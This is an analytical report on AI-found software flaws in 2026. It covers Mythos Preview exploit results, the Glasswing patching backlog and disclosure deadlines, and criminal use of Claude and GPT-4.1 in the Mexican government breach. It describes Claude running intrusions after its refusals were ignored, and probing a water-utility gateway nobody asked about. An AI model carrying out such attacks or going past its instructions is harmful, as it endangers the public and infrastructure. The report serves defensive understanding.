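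In the Firefox experiment described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages. It had to turn one of the crashes into an exploit that copied a secret file, with five trials for each group, or 250 in all. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts at an earlier version of the task. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

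Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out whichever group of crashes it started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so most of these exploits would not have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

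Another experiment covered about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the two lowest tiers | about 250–275 | 595 |
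| Crashes in the two middle tiers | 1 | a handful |
| Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but its ten cases of full control matter more, because Opus 4.6 had none. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, though an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may need only one to succeed.

The model also wrote exploits for flaws it had found itself. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of machines running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. Anthropic also has nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one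 the next morning.

Another test used flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. Mythos Preview chose 40 that seemed exploitable from a list of 100 and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The model can start from little more than a CVE number and a pointer to the fix. The two exploits that Anthropic published need a permission that well-secured machines usually switch off.

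### What it failed to exploit

Mythos Preview found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of them into a working attack, because Linux has multiple layers of defence. All its successful attacks on Linux started from an account on the machine.

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. A malicious customer could probably use the flaw to crash the shared computer, but the model failed to write an exploit that broke into it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that years of automated testing had missed. Anthropic thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

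Carlini and colleagues use results like these to distinguish defences that only make an attack tedious from those that put up a hard barrier. A model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply, so the hard barriers should hold up better.

### The claim that nobody trained it to hack

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible, because finding a flaw requires understanding what a program does rather than what its author intended, and programmers need the same skill to fix bugs.

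If the claim is right, any model that is good enough at programming will also be good at hacking, even if its maker leaves hacking out of the training. Other companies' models should then reach the same level, and officials would need to test every new general-purpose model for hacking ability, including those sold as office assistants.

The evidence is suggestive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, is also a general-purpose model. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, cites results from XBOW, a security-testing company. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites by reading the code without probing the live site, which fits a model whose strength is understanding code.

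However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word about the training, and training that was "not explicitly" meant to teach hacking could still have taught it. The training data included a great deal of text from the internet, where people publish exploits and explain how they work. The model had evidently learned from some of this text, since it referred to published walkthroughs. The safest reading of the claim seems to be that Anthropic had no programme to teach hacking.

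The timing of later jumps is also hard to predict. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date chosen to separate the two periods. Mythos Preview's score on the index is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic also didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

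Even a good forecast of general ability could miss a jump in one skill, because small gains in reliability compound over the steps of a long exploit, as they do in AISI's simulated attacks. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true, but its staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

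In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On AISI's simulated company network, the best public models had caught up by July, although that network tests a different skill from writing browser exploits.

### The sceptics

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). But in the same post he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and said that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about its timing.

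He and David Lie made a more specific criticism in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), writing that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". Software makers had yet to fix over 99% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them and outsiders couldn't check them.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the report is correct, or even that it describes a flaw.

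Contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Schneier and Lie objected that these figures don't measure how often the model raised a false alarm. A tool can rate real flaws accurately and still report many that don't exist. The 198 reports also weren't a random sample, since Anthropic sent its contractors the most serious findings.

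Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as custom financial systems and regional banking software. They thought an attacker who knew such a system well might supply the missing expertise. Anthropic reports success with programs whose source code it didn't have, after having the model reconstruct it, but its examples are browsers, phones and operating systems. It is still unclear how well this works on a bank's own software.

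### Whether cheaper models could do the same

The most cited evidence against Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained the best-known flaws Anthropic had found. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. One recovered the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another recovered most of it. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

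Fort acknowledged that the models saw only the relevant function, often with a hint, and didn't have to build an exploit. A model that reports flaws everywhere will also report the real ones. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the fixed version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

Two other security companies ran versions of the experiment, and their results appear to conflict. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole file instead of one function. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security had the model first divide the file into sections, and then a separate agent examined each one.

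| Test | What the models saw | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with context or a hint | 1 of 8 models found all of it | 8 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | Whole file | No model found all of it | No model found all of it |
| Semgrep | One function | All parts in at most 2 of 8 tries | Three leading models identified it every time |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, which the model divided up | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 tries, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 | Both models in 3 of 3 tries |

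Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tests, but found it every time with Vidoc's procedure. So Fort is right that the system matters a lot. But all three companies already knew which file to look in, while Anthropic's agents had to search all of OpenBSD and needed up to a thousand runs to find this flaw. None of the three companies tested whether the cheaper models could write a working exploit.

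### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program found in phones, cars and most other connected devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for him. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", though he also wrote that all modern AI models are now good at finding flaws.

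Mythos Preview clearly missed flaws in curl, so the usual reply that curl was an unusually hard target is only partly convincing. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there, which may have left little to find. But by late May, curl's developers had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and the scan had contributed one. Fort wrote in the comments on the penetration tester's essay that AISLE's system later found six more in the code that Mythos Preview had already checked. AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025, which may have helped.

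### What later disclosures confirmed

Most of the model's findings checked so far have been real, so the sceptics' doubts about false alarms were mostly wrong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results from May in which reviewers judged 90.6% of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical to be real. Independent security firms checked most of these findings, and Anthropic checked a few. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

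The model's severity ratings were less accurate. Reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the 1,752 findings were high or critical, so more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had claimed. In April, the agreement rate had been 89%. Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, pointed out in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) that the 90.6% applies only to the findings people had checked, about 8% of the 23,019 that the model had reported. Even the November reviews cover only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard.

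Ottenheimer had earlier questioned whether Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw. In flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), he acknowledges that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote to him to confirm that it did. Carlini also explained that after the model found the flaw, he had pointed it at a separate scaffold for writing exploits. Anthropic's original account, in which no human was involved after the first request, was therefore slightly oversimplified.

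Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, the model found a flaw that would let a criminal run a fake bank website that a visitor's browser would accept as genuine. The public models that Vidoc used only partly identified the wolfSSL flaw.

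Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model is better, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search. Epoch AI thought that earlier models might have found many of the flaws with the same money. It saw the clearest improvements in the low rate of false alarms and in judging which flaws matter.

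The evidence on writing exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On ExploitBench, the model cleanly carried out a plan for attacking Chrome's V8 engine. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had discussed the same plan with another expert and rejected it as too complex.

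Anthropic gained from the publicity, but AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc also sell tools for finding flaws, and the penetration tester's essay notes that Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was probably justified. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published in June, Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. He gave no test results for this, and in Anthropic's experiment on 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview had caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. His complaint that Anthropic still hadn't released enough data for anyone else to check its claims was better supported.

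## Project Glasswing and the race between finding flaws and fixing them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a selected group of organisations under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected other AI companies to build equally capable models soon, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If the organisations behind the most important software had such a model first, they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had equal tools. The plan works only if someone writes the fixes and users install them in that time.

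### Who got the model

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Besides up to $100 million in free usage, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations, so it set aside 25 times as much for running the model as for the people who would have to deal with many of its findings. (The model can help write patches too, so the split is less lopsided than it looks.)

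By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies often fix their own products quietly.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. That month, a US export order suspended access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

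### OpenAI's identity checks

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, instead takes applications from people and companies, checks their identity, and gives those it approves models that refuse fewer security requests.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Blue and Red, two access tiers that OpenAI introduced in August. The names come from security exercises in which a blue team defends a network and a red team attacks it with the owner's permission. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small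 number of approved customers.

An application process can include small security firms that nobody would think to invite. But an identity check only establishes who holds the account, and can't stop an approved user from misusing an exploit or a thief from taking over the account. The two companies' schemes have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a three-tier programme that security professionals apply to join.

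### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and outsiders can follow this part of the work. Anthropic gave these totals on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
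| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The first big drop in the number of flaws comes at validation, when a reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a stranger can act on. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human capacity for this work as the bottleneck. Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review; the other 3,225 went straight to maintainers. Some of the confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic admits that it lacks the capacity to report all the others, so some are still waiting.

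Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to fix the flaws. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first, because it marks nearly every finding as urgent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

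Since October, maintainers have been able to get reports sooner by enrolling in a service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, that sends them without human review, which leaves the checking to the maintainers instead of Anthropic. The curl project had found one real flaw among the five in its first Mythos report. It has since published 34 of its newer reports from Anthropic, of which it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Because reports from all sources have overwhelmed the project, it now handles those of low and medium severity in public, as ordinary bugs.

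Companies patch their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in a single release. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Meanwhile, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The customers had a weaker model but could change their own code without asking anyone, which suggests that the model seldom limits the pace of patching.

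### 217 fixes or 629

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and follows the public ledger where Anthropic lists its findings individually. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, gives the November count as 217 findings marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more candidates since early September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

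KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site about AI, compared the ledger's count of 217 with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger's count covers only entries marked "fixed", while the dashboard also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. The gap already existed in September, when Garrity noted 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

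Fixes hadn't stalled, since they rose by 208 in eight weeks on the dashboard's figures, not 15. But reports to maintainers rose by about 2,800 in the same period, or about 13 for every new patch, so VulnCheck's larger point still holds. By November, maintainers had fixed 4% of the reported findings on the stricter count and 12% on the looser one. Many reports were only weeks old, though, and some of the unreviewed ones will turn out to be false alarms.

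KIberblick, which runs its own small AI-assisted search, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one. It says 80% of them now have fixes. The sample is tiny and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but the figure is consistent with the idea that maintainers act faster when they receive fewer, better reports.

### A small backlog

In June, Schneier thought it "weird" that almost nobody had patched the flaws Glasswing had found, but an ordinary backlog may be enough to explain it.

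Suppose the volunteers on an open-source project have 24 hours a week between them for security reports. Checking a report takes one hour. Half the reports describe real flaws, and fixing each of those takes another four hours. A report therefore takes three hours on average, so the volunteers can handle eight a week and will keep up if six arrive.

If AI tools triple the number of reports to 18 a week and only eight are fixed, the queue grows by ten a week. After 12 weeks, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 weeks, or 105 days. Under the usual rules, the finder may publish the flaw after 90 days. If the limit were 30 days, new reports would start to miss it in the fourth week.

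AI can also help with the repairs. The 18 reports take 54 hours a week. If a model halves the time needed for each fix, the total falls to 36 hours. If the finder also removes every false alarm before sending the reports, the total falls to 27 hours, which is still more than the volunteers have.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Releasing a patch starts another race, because the patch shows attackers where to look. Suppose an update adds a line that rejects usernames longer than 256 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can guess that the old one mishandles long names. An attacker can then send a long name to an unpatched copy and, if it crashes, use the crash to develop an exploit. Open-source projects publish the changed lines, but if the source code is secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which takes more skill.

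Language models are good at all of these steps, as Mythos Preview's exploits for already fixed Linux flaws showed. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that it is now a reasonable, though imperfect, model to assume attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch is released. Silvanovich works on Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies.

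Project Zero used to give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then give users 30 more to install the patch before it published the details. It has dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can read the patch anyway and the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. It will now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

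Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too. The number of duplicates in the ledger offers some support for this, rising from 2 in September to 1,654 in November, although Anthropic's own models may have logged some of the same flaws twice.

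Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that staff would rush to fix flaws with deadlines before worse flaws without them, and that makers who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. These are good objections, and they are why Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages. But a longer deadline protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

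### What time-to-exploit figures measure

The time from disclosure to attack varies a lot. Attackers exploited the React flaw within a day or so of its disclosure, and the PHP flaw before it was disclosed.

Such figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited. Even if attackers typically exploit those within a day, a typical patch may not come under attack that quickly, because most flaws are never known to be exploited. The figures can also be too high, because they measure the time to the first attack that somebody noticed, and earlier attacks may have been missed. Silvanovich's zero is better understood as a planning assumption, and a sensible one for a bank, which can't know in advance which patches attackers will pick.

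Defenders are far slower. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If an exploit appears on the first day, systems are exposed for almost all of those three months. An even faster exploit would add very little to that exposure, whereas halving the time taken to install patches would cut it by about six weeks.

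### The risk of hurrying

Installing every update immediately is also risky. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company that later joined Glasswing, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and some banks had trouble serving customers. The update contained new data for detecting attacks, not a fix for a flaw, but it went to all customers at once, which urgent patching also encourages.

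Supervisors who ask banks to patch faster are partly exchanging the risk of a cyberattack for the risk of an outage. A careful bank tries an update on a copy of its systems, then on a few real machines, and then on the rest. Shortening these steps leaves less time to notice a problem. Installing more updates also creates more chances for one to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 500 breaks something important. A bank that installs 50 a year can expect one such outage every ten years, while a bank that installs 250 can expect one every two years. Whatever the actual rate, outages grow in proportion to the number of updates, and they grow faster if the bank also tests less.

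A bank can sometimes avoid the choice by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking outside access to it until it has tested the patch. Silvanovich writes that some software makers are experimenting with temporarily disabling the affected code. This works only for features that customers can do without for a few days.

### More flaws found, and more exploited

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic, put the total above 100,000 by mid-November and reported that VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. According to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, from the blog Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also credited language models.

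VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. The count leaves out flaws Glasswing's partners found in their own products, but most of the surge still seems to have come from other people using other tools.

Clubic also reported VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. This is partly reassuring, since attackers evidently aren't using most of what AI finds. But if the total has doubled and the share is the same, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. If defenders had only been finding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half.

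The calculation is rough. Attackers may still exploit some of this year's flaws, which would raise the share, but security companies may simply be catching more of the attacks. The figures also don't show whether the attackers used AI.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic, including one in Ghost, a program for running online publications. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, there would be about six. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was oversold. It could equally mean that Glasswing is working, and that users installed the fixes before attackers took an interest. With only two cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

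### Who gains, and when

The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run assumes that a program has a limited number of flaws worth exploiting. In the backlog example, suppose the code contains 216 real flaws that a model can find. At nine a week, the model finds them all in 24 weeks, and the volunteers fix the last one in week 54. After that, developers can have a model check new code before release, so most new flaws never reach users. Anthropic also suggests rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. Meanwhile, attackers have to find a new flaw whenever developers patch one they were using.

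The argument that attackers have the advantage during the transition rests on the 54 weeks when many flaws are known to somebody but not yet fixed. Each patch also reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit on machines that haven't installed it. Anthropic accepts this argument, and warned in May that the interim period "presents new risks". Its head start was also short, since public models had caught up with its model on AISI's simulated company network by July. By September, maintainers had patched only 421 of the flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source code.

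These two arguments are compatible, and the evidence so far fits both. Mozilla's experience shows what the long run might look like for a well-funded team whose product updates itself. The open-source ledger, the slow installation of patches and the apparent doubling of exploited flaws seem more typical of the transition. On balance, attackers seem to have gained somewhat in 2026, though much less than the number of newly found flaws would suggest.

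How long the transition lasts depends less on the models than on how quickly people can test and install fixes. The long-run argument also assumes that programmers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones, and that somebody still maintains the software. Both assumptions are reasonable for a browser but much less reasonable for a payment system built on old code from a supplier that has closed. The bank may be able to find the flaw but have nobody who can safely fix it.

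## The breach of Mexican government agencies and other criminal use of AI

Attackers don't need to find new flaws if their targets haven't patched old ones. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one unidentified person broke into at least nine Mexican government bodies and took about 150 gigabytes of data. The attacker used two commercial AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude, and ran Claude in Claude Code, a program that lets the model execute commands on a computer. The campaign ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

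### What the attacker took

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the campaign because the attacker had left records of conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments, according to *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave an early count of ten agencies and a financial institution, but Gambit's full report in April put the number of public bodies at nine.

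The largest item listed in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* is 195 million tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates. The attacker may not have copied every record. The reported 150 gigabytes of data would average about 770 bytes per record, and Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a tool that let the attacker look up entries in the government's own database.

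The tax authority and the electoral institute said they had found no sign of a break-in, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Monterrey's water utility had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but Gambit's evidence there concerns January 2026. Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts, so the conversations were evidently real, but that doesn't confirm how much data was taken from the agencies.

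### What the person did and what the models did

The attacker chose to target the Mexican government, did some of the hacking by hand and sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran those programs on the agencies' computers. Live Science reports that the prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, and that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attacker directed the work throughout, sending an average of about 20 prompts a day over seven weeks, with roughly five commands per prompt.

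A program sent GPT-4.1 the data that Claude had collected from 305 internal servers. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,597 reports, which the attacker gave back to Claude. Gambit's Curtis Simpson told Bloomberg that these reports listed the next internal targets and the credentials to use on them. A criminal group would normally need several analysts to do this work.

The attacker also asked Claude where else to find government identities. Simpson took this as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic, so the model may have influenced the choice of victims as well as the methods.

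Claude refused some requests, including requests to build certain tools. It also questioned whether the operation was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation, and called the attacker's instructions to delete logs and command history "red flags". The refusals did not stop the attacker. OpenAI said that its own models had refused requests that broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless GPT-4.1 didn't recognise that the requests it received were part of an attack, which is possible because a request to summarise a server's contents can look like ordinary office work.

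### The attempt on Monterrey's water system

In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, describes the intrusion at the Monterrey utility. The attacker, already inside the office network, told Claude to map it. Claude found a server that connects the office network to the equipment that runs the water and drainage system. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial equipment, and the attacker had shown no knowledge of any. Claude recognised what the server was, rated it a valuable target, read the maker's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

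The failure in Monterrey is only mildly reassuring, because the early version of Mythos Preview also got stuck on the office side of AISI's simulated power plant, and a later version got through.

Dragos found nothing new in the techniques. Claude's main program for the intrusion had 17,000 lines in 49 modules, all built on publicly available methods. But Claude's speed impressed the investigators. In two days, it turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a professional one, fixing problems as they came up.

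### Gaps that ordinary security would have closed

Gambit found that the attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Expert Insights names unpatched systems, weak password management and poor segmentation as major causes. Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others.

Patches would have closed many of the ways in, better-protected passwords would have made it harder to move between machines, and segmentation would have limited what one stolen password opened. A single password was apparently enough to protect the industrial gateway in Monterrey. None of these measures required new technology, though a government with thousands of old servers may need years to adopt them.

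### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The Mexican attacker wasn't the first to use Claude this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

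This figure is not directly comparable with the 75% in Mexico, because one is a share of a whole operation and the other a share of remote hacking activity. Neither accounts for how important each action was. Choosing a target, for example, is one decision out of thousands, but the rest of the attack depends on it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that all kinds of attackers have since adopted the same way of working. A group linked to Russian intelligence set up agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media using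 Claude access keys stolen from customers, who paid for the usage.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. Either the safeguards on the stronger models worked, or the attackers didn't need those models. Either way, keeping Mythos Preview from the public did not stop the attacks already under way with weaker models.

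### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched it to the ATT&CK framework. It identified 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, covering all 14 stages of an attack. It also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100.

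The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56%. The dangerous users now differed from the others in orchestration, meaning how far they had organised the AI to carry out linked steps of an attack by itself, and no longer in technical skill.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes Anthropic as saying it picked accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Busy attackers leave more detail, so the sample probably contains too many of them. That bias should apply throughout the year, so it is less likely to explain the increase. But Anthropic may have become better at catching serious attackers, or less serious ones may have moved to other companies' models. The study also doesn't show how many of the 13,873 actions did any harm.

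### Why breach statistics can't settle the matter

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a widely used annual analysis of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with exploited software flaws and 13% with stolen credentials, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Exploited flaws had accounted for 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials had been the most common starting point in every previous edition.

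The dates don't fit well with AI as the cause. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. That period ended before the Mexican campaign began and five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's researchers mostly blame slow patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks.

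The percentages are also easy to misread. The 13% counts only the first step of a breach. Attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password software. The share of breaches that start with a flaw can also rise without any increase in the number of such breaches. Suppose flaws start 200 of 1,000 breaches one year, or 20%. If better login security then cuts the other 800 to 445, the 200 that start with flaws will make up 31% of the new total.

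Even perfect statistics of this kind would reveal little about the use of AI. A victim's logs record which commands arrived, not whether a person or a model wrote them, and a script that Claude assembles from public techniques looks much like a human's. Investigators usually learn about the AI because the attacker was careless. Gambit found the Mexican attacker's conversations online, and eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that it also found 28 chat sessions on an exposed server belonging to the ransomware group Aur0ra. The other evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own customers. A careful criminal who runs an open-weight model privately leaves neither kind of trace, so the known cases must be an undercount, though nobody knows by how much.

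A full transcript still leaves out what the attacker would have managed without AI, and that comparison is the one that matters.

### Attacks on banks since August 2026

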